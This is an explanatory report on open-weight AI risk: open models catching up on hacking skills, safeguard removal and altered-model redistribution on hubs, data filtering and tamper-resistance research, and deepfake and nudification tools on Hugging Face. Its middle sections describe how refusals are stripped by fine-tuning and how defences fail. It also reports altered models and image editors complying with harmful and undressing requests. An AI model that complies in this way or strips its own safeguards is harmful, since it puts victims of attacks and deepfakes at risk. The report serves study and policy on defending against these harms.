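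A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert wrote on 30 October that the argument largely still held, but added "I'm nervous about it" and conceded that "fine" may have been the wrong word for the upheaval ahead. The disclosures don't settle whether the argument holds. A disclosure means that somebody reported a flaw, often so that others could fix it, and most of the harm depends on whether attackers exploit the flaw before it is fixed.

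Two months is also a short time to look for harm, because criminals need time to learn a tool and victims may take months to discover a break-in. The developer of a closed model can publish the cases of misuse it catches, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines leaves no record for a developer to publish. Investigators may find an attack without learning which model the attacker used. Public reports therefore probably miss more misuse of open models than of closed ones.

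The hub probably does less to help attackers get GLM-5.3 than it does for small models. Vonk notes that GLM-5.3 comes in 141 files and needs data-centre hardware, and an attacker who can get that hardware could also download the model by torrent. In Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome bug into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. As models that run at home gain such skills, hubs will matter more because they make those models easy to find and download.

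### Biology

The lag is harder to measure for biological weapons. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, but nobody can safely test whether a model's advice would produce a dangerous pathogen. Evaluators have to rely on substitutes, such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the US models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models did. CAISI graded compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer could score as highly as a correct one. The scores therefore measure the model's safeguards rather than its skill in biology.

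The gap in general science was small. On a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%. Solving such problems is very different from helping someone grow and spread a pathogen, which also takes materials and practical skill.

AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields, and there is good reason to expect a difference. Z.ai could improve GLM-5.3 by letting it practise hacking on computers, where feedback is quick and cheap. Feedback from laboratory work is slow and expensive, so open developers might catch up more slowly in fields that depend on it. Factual knowledge, which models learn from text, could spread faster. A six-month lag would also help defenders less in biology. A software company can release a fix in that time, but developing, testing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes much longer.

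### Preparation time for defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. While only closed models have a capability, their developers can give defenders access to it first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, in which trusted organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. These organisations had a little under five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

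After a flaw is found, developers have to write, test and ship a fix, and users have to install it. If that takes six months and open models catch up in four, attackers have two months to find the same flaw and use it. The number of machines that had the fix before the open model arrived is therefore a better measure of how well defenders used those months than the number of flaws they found.

Much of the head start can be wasted before anyone writes a fix. A small software project or a hospital outside the early-access programme may be unable to use the closed model, and it learns of its flaws only when someone else reports them. For such defenders, an open-weight model may be the first good tool they can get, even though its release can end the head start for defenders who had early access. Z.ai says that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel,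 and it offers to scan open-source projects for bugs.

Defenders also lose time to the patch gap, the delay between a fix's publication and its release to users. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed at most two days for each Firefox attack. A fix that Mozilla published just after one weekly release could therefore leave users exposed for about five days before the next. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship and move them from test versions to the public release faster. Computers that never get updates remain exposed however long the lag is.

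A piece in Lawfare, a US website on law and national security, argues that governments should focus on strengthening their own and companies' systems, because they cannot keep dangerous models from bad actors for long. The measured lags support the claim that they cannot do so for long, at least for hacking. But even a few months' delay helps defenders who are already fixing weaknesses, so governments still have reason to slow the spread as well as strengthen systems. AISI likewise recommends both, pointing organisations to official British advice on basic security while it studies ways to make open-weight releases safer.

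## How safeguards are lost and altered copies persist

Closed models give defenders a head start only because developers control who uses them. An open-weight model runs on computers its developer doesn't control, so the developer cannot filter requests, watch for abuse or close accounts.

Some developers, including Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia, publish filters for their models, but these are separate programs that users can leave out. A company that hosts an open-weight model can filter what its own customers do, but those customers can switch to another host or run the model themselves. A model's trained refusals come with every download, but users can remove them by altering the weights, and research on how refusals work has made this easier.

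Developers also lose the chance to correct mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The company could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model released in August that people were soon downloading over 3 million times a month.

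### Counting the altered copies

People who remove a model's safeguards often share the result on a hub. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts such models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. It found 17,727 candidate repositories and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them into types. GPT-5 classified 5,367 as irrelevant. Of the rest, 3,471 were original safeguard-removed models, 8,164 were compressed copies of such models, mostly for use on home computers, and 725 were merges and datasets.

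The people who remove safeguards from models are mostly different from those who copy the altered models. At least 1,055 accounts published altered models of their own, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Copying is far more concentrated, and three redistributors made 52% of the copies. The largest runs a partly automated service that takes requests from users. 10a Labs saw no sign that redistributors coordinate with the people who alter the models, and they don't need to, because the altered models are public.

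About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, when someone released software that made the alteration much easier. Over the next four and a half months, the rate rose to about 338 a month. The software accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, but it probably does not explain the whole rise, because people made roughly 155 a month in other ways, well above the old total of 89. This is uncertain because about a fifth of all the originals carried no sign of how people had made them.

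10a Labs also searched GitHub for applications that use safeguard-removed models and found 1,643. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or otherwise exploiting the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots were the most common type of application, at 37%. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025, and the growth began months before the surge in altered models. Application makers seem to care more about how easily they can run a model than about the number of models available, which makes the redistributors' work important.

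These are counts of repositories, not of people harmed. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total (a star is GitHub's version of a bookmark), or roughly seven each, so most probably had few users. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgement or test whether the models still refused requests. It cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so the label "uncensored" is only partly accurate. The count could also be too low, because a keyword search misses altered models with ordinary names, and the study left out ModelScope and private copies.

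### The arithmetic of removal

With 8,164 copies of 3,471 originals, each original has about 2.4 copies on average. If Hugging Face deleted an original, those copies would stay up under other accounts. But the three largest redistributors had published 2,905, 936 and 364 copies, so deleting theirs as well would make a large difference:

| What the hub deletes | Copies left | Copies left per original |
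|---|---|---|
| All the originals | 8,164 | 2.4 |
| The originals and the largest redistributor's copies | 5,259 | 1.5 |
| The originals and the three largest redistributors' copies | 3,959 | 1.1 |

Copying is concentrated in a few accounts, which makes it efficient but also makes the copies easier to remove. A hub could delete more than half of them by acting against three accounts. Acting against the people who alter models would achieve less, because the 22 most active published 31% of the originals and most copies of their work are in other people's accounts.

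The average is 2.4 copies per original, but the number varies widely between models. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while other producers' originals averaged 1.9. The models people most want to use are probably the hardest to remove.

One of the three redistributors has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account. If nobody replaced the copies, the average fell from 2.4 to 2.1. 10a Labs says the copies persist elsewhere but does not say how many.

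New copies can quickly replace deleted ones. If 338 new originals appeared each month and each were copied 2.4 times on average, the hub would gain about 800 copies a month. At that rate, other accounts that took over the three redistributors' work would replace the 4,205 deleted copies in a little over five months. Deletion also doesn't remove files that people have already downloaded or posted on other hubs.

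Banning whole accounts would also remove many ordinary models. One of the three redistributors had published more than 26,000 models, and only 364 of them were in the count of altered models. To avoid that, Hugging Face would have to remove altered models individually, as it did with one marketed for cyberattacks. Even then, removal would mainly make altered models harder for new users to find.

### Filtering the training data

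Developers cannot enforce safeguards after release, so they have to build in protection beforehand. One way is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. If a model has learned how to make a pathogen more infectious but has also learned to refuse to discuss it, an attacker only has to remove the refusal. Doing the same to a model that never learned the facts would expose much less.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They filtered the training data to keep the models from learning things that could help someone make a biological weapon. A simple program searched every document for words from a list of suspicious terms, and more than 90% of the documents passed this check. A small language model then read the rest and discarded those that seemed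 dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second check and discarded every document that the word search had caught, about 8% of the main training data.

The researchers tested the models with questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Some questions were too easy to guess. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for chance. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their general knowledge and reasoning did not noticeably suffer.

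The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, over 10,000 weight updates. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid those added safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

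O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, and renting them for that long would probably cost less than $200. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power, and note that the biology, chemistry and hacking datasets behind their test cost over $200,000 to create. But nobody has measured how much text an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

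Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information it is given later. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the question, the filtered models answered well. A safeguard added after training blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Filtering would therefore give less protection when a model is connected to a search engine, although the user could search without the model. Filtering seems to work poorly against toxic language as well, probably because producing it requires no specialised facts.

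OpenAI got much less from filtering gpt-oss. It removed some hazardous biology data and roughly halved several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. With refusals removed from both, the models did about equally well on biology. This result may be consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because half of a large dataset may still contain most of the same facts. But readers can learn little from a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data unless the developer gives details.

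Two studies from 2026 tried to improve on filtering. Both used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous skills. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because an otherwise harmless article can contain a few revealing sentences. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Token and document filtering both worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the models that worry people are much larger.

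However, the 7,000-fold figure describes how little the model learned, and an attacker cares about how much it would cost to teach it the rest. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured that cost. They also tried a new method, in which they filtered out medical documents and then, at regular intervals during training, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the documents they had removed. They counted how much medical text each model had to read before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The results for models with about 1 billion weights were:

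| Defence | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, plus "unlearning" after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering, plus suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

The new method took an attacker about 20 times longer to undo than document filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. But an attacker could still undo it with 2.09 million tokens of text, equivalent to about 200 research papers at 10,000 tokens each. That is about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens used in the model's original training.

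Differences between the studies may explain why filtering withstood 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' work but failed after 0.1 million in Glarou and Jaggi's. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialised questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical text, which probably improves as soon as the model picks up the vocabulary and style. They also used smaller models, and medicine is a much wider subject. Nobody will know how long a filter would protect a large modern model until someone applies both tests to one.

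Models trained on genomes or proteins raise the same problem. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers improved some potentially dangerous skills of Evo 2, a genome model, by fine-tuning it on the viral genomes its developers had left out of its training data. The researchers had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much the filtering had achieved. The paper also describes an alternative: developers confine dangerous knowledge to a small group of weights during training and delete those weights before release. They could then keep the complete model for trusted users and publish the reduced one.

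### Training that resists alteration

Developers can also try to make a model's refusals harder to remove while leaving its knowledge intact. PATCHER, a method from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), simulates the attack during training. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers and records the change in each weight. The developer then trains the original to keep giving safe answers even with those changes added to its weights, and repeats the cycle many times.

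Researchers tested PATCHER on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, using an attack that mixed 200 harmful examples into 800 harmless ones. After the attack, a model with ordinary safety training complied with 56% of harmful requests on one test, and the PATCHER model complied with 18%. PATCHER also cut compliance by more than half on two other tests. But most of the protection was gone when the attack used a different collection of harmful examples. The ordinary model then complied with 76% of requests on the first test, and the PATCHER model with 71%. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

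Developers of such defences usually choose their own tests, which makes their results hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, much as a determined attacker would. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a damaged model would be little use to a criminal. All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74.

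Five of those models were versions of Llama 3 with special defences. The most successful defence lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model with it scored only 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues themselves then applied seven defences to three models, with little more success. They did not test PATCHER or data filtering.

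Some defences did work against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. One cut a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. People often weaken safeguards by accident, and Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more willing to give harmful answers. A defence that a determined attacker can defeat might therefore still preserve refusals in many derived models whose makers never meant to remove them.

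### Attacking a model before release

A developer that cannot prevent others from altering its model can still test how dangerous an altered version would be. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. They produced a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost no requests, then trained it further in biology and hacking.

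The biology training raised the model's scores considerably, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The researchers compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It generally did better than other open-weight models, though often only slightly.

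The hacking training achieved much less. The model practised on 264 security puzzles but hardly improved. It failed all five simulated network attacks unless the researchers gave it hints. Its mistakes mostly came from managing time poorly, using tools clumsily and giving up too early, and the training did little to fix these problems.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached "High" in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

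The experiment was a stronger test than checking whether the released model refuses, because attackers will modify the model. Few of them could match OpenAI's training methods. Still, the researchers list several ways they might have underestimated the danger. Their datasets were small, they gave the model only simple tools, and they did not put back the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker can also return to the same weights years later with better methods. On the other hand, the researchers did not fine-tune the other open-weight models in their comparison, so gpt-oss probably added less to what attackers could already do than the scores suggest.

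That comparison measures marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on it alone. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total danger rises to a level nobody would have accepted in one step. Developers therefore also need an absolute limit on the total danger.

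In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object to leaving the decision to release a model to its developer. They point out that OpenAI judged its own model by its own rules, without outside oversight. Within weeks, they write, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. They want shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They add that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release. But OpenAI had assumed that people would make such versions, so their number does not show that its decision was wrong. That depends on what the altered models can do, which OpenAI had tried to measure.

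### What developers report and what remains unsolved

Developers report few of these precautions. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language models or model families of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing what an attacker could do by altering the model. None mentioned training the model to resist alteration or releasing it in stages. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have taken precautions without reporting them.

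"Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management" lists 16 problems, several of which concern the limits of filtering training data. Filtering works best when dangerous knowledge is separate from useful knowledge, but attackers and defenders need to know much the same things about software flaws. A model trained without that knowledge would be worse at finding bugs for the people who fix them. So filtering may be least useful against hacking, where open-weight models have most clearly gained dangerous skills.

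Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how well a safeguard resists alteration. They often report that a new defence withstands thousands of harmful examples, but when other teams attack safeguards added after training, the best last only several hundred training steps. Even a defence that lasted for thousands of steps might take an attacker only a few minutes and tens of dollars to remove. Companies have little commercial reason to work on stronger defences, since they would pay for them while much of the benefit went to others.

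To remove every copy of an altered model, a hub would need a reliable way to recognise the copies. Labels naming a model's parent help only when uploaders fill them in honestly. A developer can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but quantization, fine-tuning or merging can erase it. Researchers can also compare two models' weights to see whether one came from the other. Comparing a single pair takes little compute, but mapping a whole hub would take millions of comparisons, and current methods do not handle merged models.

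## Harmful content on hubs and how it is moderated

Readers can learn little from an uncensored language model's page about how people will use it, but other models on hubs have a much clearer purpose. Thousands are each made to generate pictures of one particular real person, and some are openly meant for sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of a person naked or having sex, made without that person's consent.

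Sexual deepfakes are the clearest documented harm from models on hubs. Someone can use a deepfake for blackmail or pass it around a school as soon as they make it, whereas a model that finds software flaws does no damage until somebody uses it to break into a computer. Models that make deepfakes of a particular person should also be among the easiest for a hub to find, because the filename often includes the victim's name.

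### Models of real people

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion can produce realistic images of people, but most people's faces weren't in its training data. To make it depict a particular person, someone trains a LoRA, the small add-on file described earlier, on photographs of that person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports tutorials and model descriptions suggesting that as few as 20 photographs, a 24 GB graphics card and 15 minutes are enough. Anyone who downloads the file can then make as many images of the person as they like.

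To measure how common such files had become by the end of 2024, the three researchers counted the models that Civitai uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total. The first appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai opened. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image generator that made better pictures and was cheap to fine-tune. In December 2024, users added almost 2,400 models. Some of the people tagged as celebrities were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

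The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of the accounts had shared only one model, and one account had shared 975. Money probably wasn't the main motive, since users had tipped all the makers combined about $1,500.

Hawkins and colleagues then compared Civitai with Hugging Face. They examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, excluding rarely downloaded ones, and judged from each variant's name and description whether its maker meant it to imitate a real person.

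| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Made to imitate a real person | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |
| Downloads of those models | About 78,000 a month | About 1.48 million in total |

About 96% of the people imitated were women. The two percentages are only roughly comparable because the Civitai sample contained just LoRAs, while the Hugging Face sample included other kinds of variant.

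For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run any of the models, so they could not say how many people used them for pornography. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and 0.2% "nude". These tags probably understate how many models were meant for sexual images, since Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people and uploaders had good reason to avoid the words. Download counts don't show how many pictures people made.

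Hugging Face's content policy prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, so nearly all of the 197 models probably broke this rule. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on its own pages but not the models that could produce them, so an uploader could stay within the rules by choosing preview images that were not suggestive.

### Requests to image-editing Spaces

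Newer image-editing models don't need a LoRA for each victim. The user needs only one photograph of a person and types the change they want. They can do this for free in the browser on a Space.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, studied these tools in the summer of 2026. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) first collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of those that produce images or video. There were nearly 500 of these, according to a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only 3% of them, or about 15, contained any check on the output, and none checked the user's text or photograph.

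There were few checks, and most of them used a program that comes with Stable Diffusion. It scans each generated image for nudity and, if it finds any, shows the user an error message instead. It cannot detect whether the person pictured consented or exists, so it blocks all nudity.

The lack of a filter on a Space would matter less if the underlying model refused harmful requests. The researchers therefore tested nine models that power the most prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked it in plain words, without any tricks, to undress the person. Seven of the nine models complied.

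Finally, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces of their own to see what people would ask for. The Spaces had no sexual branding and returned an error message instead of an image for every request. In one week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. The researchers used another model, Google's Gemma 4, to sort the requests and checked some of its decisions by hand.

The researchers classed 73% of the requests, about 790, as sexual. Of these, 83% were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the user's photograph, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests, or 6.7%, targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of the requests involved recognisable public figures. The rest seemed to show ordinary people, though the researchers could not tell how many of the photographs were real.

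These percentages describe a few image-editing Spaces, not Hugging Face as a whole. The site had 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces at the time, and most of its models have nothing to do with editing photographs. The percentages may not describe image editing in general either. ChatGPT and Gemini can remove a background but mostly refuse to undress people, so users with sexual requests have more reason to try an unknown Space. To protect privacy, the researchers also recorded no accounts or addresses, so a user who reworded a request after each error message would count several times.

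Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. That is reasonable if they are comparing their Spaces with ones that are advertised that way. A well-known photo editor with many ordinary users could have a much lower share. But about 53 sexual requests involving minors in one week, on Spaces that nobody had promoted, would be alarming even if they were a tiny fraction of the total.

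### What a hub can control

A hub can limit harmful content in several ways, some more far-reaching than others. It can write rules, but these do little unless someone enforces them. It can also change its search results. Bouchaud and Semenzin found undressing tools through a simple search for Spaces with an adult-content label. Hugging Face could stop listing the tools there, but anyone with the address could still visit them. They also found posts on the site that compared undressing services by price and by how well each preserved the victim's face. Hugging Face could remove these posts as easily as a forum removes comments.

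Gating a model discourages people who are only curious and records who requested access, but anyone willing to accept the terms can usually download it. Removing the file stops new downloads from that page but does not affect existing copies.

A hub has much more power over a Space, because the Space runs on the hub's own servers. If Hugging Face removes a Space that undresses people in photos, everyone who relied on it loses the tool. A user could copy the Space's code and run it elsewhere, but would need a suitable graphics card and some skill, and many people use Spaces because they have neither.

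Hugging Face has reportedly said that it would not be technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. This claim has some merit, because each Space is a program whose author decides what form the requests and results take, and some Spaces pass the work to outside services. A single filter would have to handle all of these variations. But Hugging Face could require image generators running on its hardware to include a working nudity check, and then it would only have to verify that the check was there.

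Hugging Face could also test the Spaces themselves. On its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics announced on 5 August that it had built a prototype that does this automatically and had used it to find Spaces that can produce such images. The prototype doesn't filter requests, so it doesn't fully address Hugging Face's objection, but it shows that the company could, without reading everything users type, compile a list of Spaces for its moderators to review.

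### GPT-4chan

An early dispute over removal concerned a language model called GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made it in 2022 by fine-tuning an open-weight model on more than three years of posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism. He used it to run bots that posted thousands of messages on the board, and put the weights on Hugging Face.

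Hugging Face at first kept the model available for download but turned off the box that let visitors try it in the browser, and relied on warnings on the model card. After many researchers objected, it blocked downloads too. By then people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

Turning off the browser version was a sensible first step, because it stopped casual use while leaving the model available to people who study hate speech. But anyone with the weights could still have run a bot, as Kilcher had done. Hugging Face had to judge whether the model's value to researchers justified letting everyone else have it. That judgement is much easier for a LoRA that makes pornography of a named actress, because it has no comparable research use.

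### Civitai's ban and the move to Hugging Face

Civitai changed its rules mostly when other companies put pressure on it. In 2023, after the news site 404 Media investigated the images people were making with Civitai's own generator, the hub began to block requests that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that the filter blocked such requests for some famous singers but still let through sexual images of other celebrities. OctoML, which had supplied computing for the generator, stopped doing business with Civitai.

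Payment companies forced a much larger change in May 2025, when Civitai banned models of real people altogether. A hub that sells memberships and credits depends on card payments, so card processors can threaten its income in a way that victims and journalists cannot. Processors can also push a hub to ban lawful material, and they don't have to explain their decisions to its users.

After the ban, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is equal to about 15% of the "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The other 85% may have become harder to get, though nobody knows how many people kept private copies.

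*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a July 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, found that a few accounts had uploaded most of the files. It also described a public search tool, separate from Hugging Face, that helped people find them. Hiding all the files from Hugging Face's own search results would have made little difference to people who used that tool.

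More than a week after 404 Media's report, the models were still up. Transformer then sent Hugging Face links to those it had examined, including one intended for sexual images of an actress as a teenager. The company removed some of them but did not ban the main uploaders. Its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said the team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and asked people to report what they found. She did not answer when Transformer asked whether the company looked for such models itself.

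A year later, many of those files were gone, but most of the accounts apparently remained. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user with more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. Hugging Face did not reply before publication.

Until May 2025, Hugging Face had a stricter written rule on deepfake models than Civitai and hosted far fewer of them. The difference in numbers probably owed more to Civitai's convenience for people who make images than to the rule, because when Civitai banned these models, thousands arrived on Hugging Face and many stayed. Hugging Face's rule depends on outsiders to report each file, which is slow when one person uploads hundreds at a time, so suspending those uploaders would be quicker.

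Hugging Face can act fast in other cases. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found an account publishing fake models that stole passwords and keys, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Malware is easier to judge, since there is no legitimate reason to disguise it as a model and it attacks the hub's own users. But a LoRA whose filename names both a real woman and a pornographic image generator is not much harder to judge.

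### Models marketed for cyberattacks

The rules are harder to apply to language models that have lost their safeguards. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated that its maker had altered it for "offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Transformer, 11 November) that many similar models remained.

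Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, so whether a model is banned depends on what it was designed to do. In July the site had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored", and most of their makers could say that they had only removed refusals. Such a model will help with an attack, but it will also help a novelist with a violent scene or a security worker with malware that other models refuse to discuss.

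The same account's other altered version of GLM-5.3 stayed up behind a form, without the words about offensive use, although its maker said that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The way a model is advertised may therefore affect whether Hugging Face removes it, but advertising a model for attacks does not always lead to removal. Stokel-Walker found models that openly advertised offensive hacking and were still available. The makers of one said they had tested it on producing ransomware and keyloggers, programs that secretly record what a person types.

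The company did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and not the others. Perhaps somebody had reported only that one, which would match its handling of the deepfake models in 2025, when it removed files that journalists had sent it and left similar ones in place.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that handing out finished versions to everyone was another matter. A hub that hosts these versions may save a skilled group an afternoon's work, but it can also give such a tool to people who could not have altered the model themselves.

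The people closest to the technique disagree about how much of this a hub should allow. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the refusal-removal program Heretic, says most demand for altered models comes from legitimate research. Woodward accepts that security professionals find them useful for investigating flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work, wants something between full control by developers and the removal of nearly every limit.

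Weidmann's claim would be easier to assess if hubs knew more about who downloads these models. Hugging Face could require approval for models aimed at offensive security and ask applicants who they are and what they plan to test. Some applicants would lie, and the files would leak, but an uploader could no longer offer ransomware help to every visitor. Professionals would wait perhaps a day for approval.

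### Complaints and questions since July 2026

AI Forensics had warned Hugging Face of its findings before publishing them on 28 July. The company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. This response puts the fault mainly with the developers who write the code for Spaces, but Hugging Face decides which code it will run.

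Officials from two governments responded within days. Loupia (2026) reported on 30 July, in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, had referred the matter to the European Commission; to Pharos, the French police service that receives reports of illegal online content; and to Arcom, the French media regulator.

On the same day, Hassan, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. She asked what review a Space went through before the public could use it, how many Spaces the company had identified as able to make such images, and how many it had removed. She also asked whether it had ever tried to filter requests or outputs and what had prevented it. She wanted answers by 20 August.

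Her questions concern the weakest part of the evidence. Outsiders can count what is on the site, but only Hugging Face knows how many reports it receives, how long it takes to act on them and how often a removed model returns under another name. The company had no legal duty to reply, because the letter was not a subpoena. It also did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked about the October removal, which suggests that it had not become much more willing to explain its decisions.

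### The law in Europe

The European Union's ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers sexual material involving children. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their global annual turnover.

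The ban also covers AI systems that were not built to produce such material. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not put an AI system on the European market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against producing it, such as abuse detection. Nearly all of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited would have had trouble showing any such safeguards.

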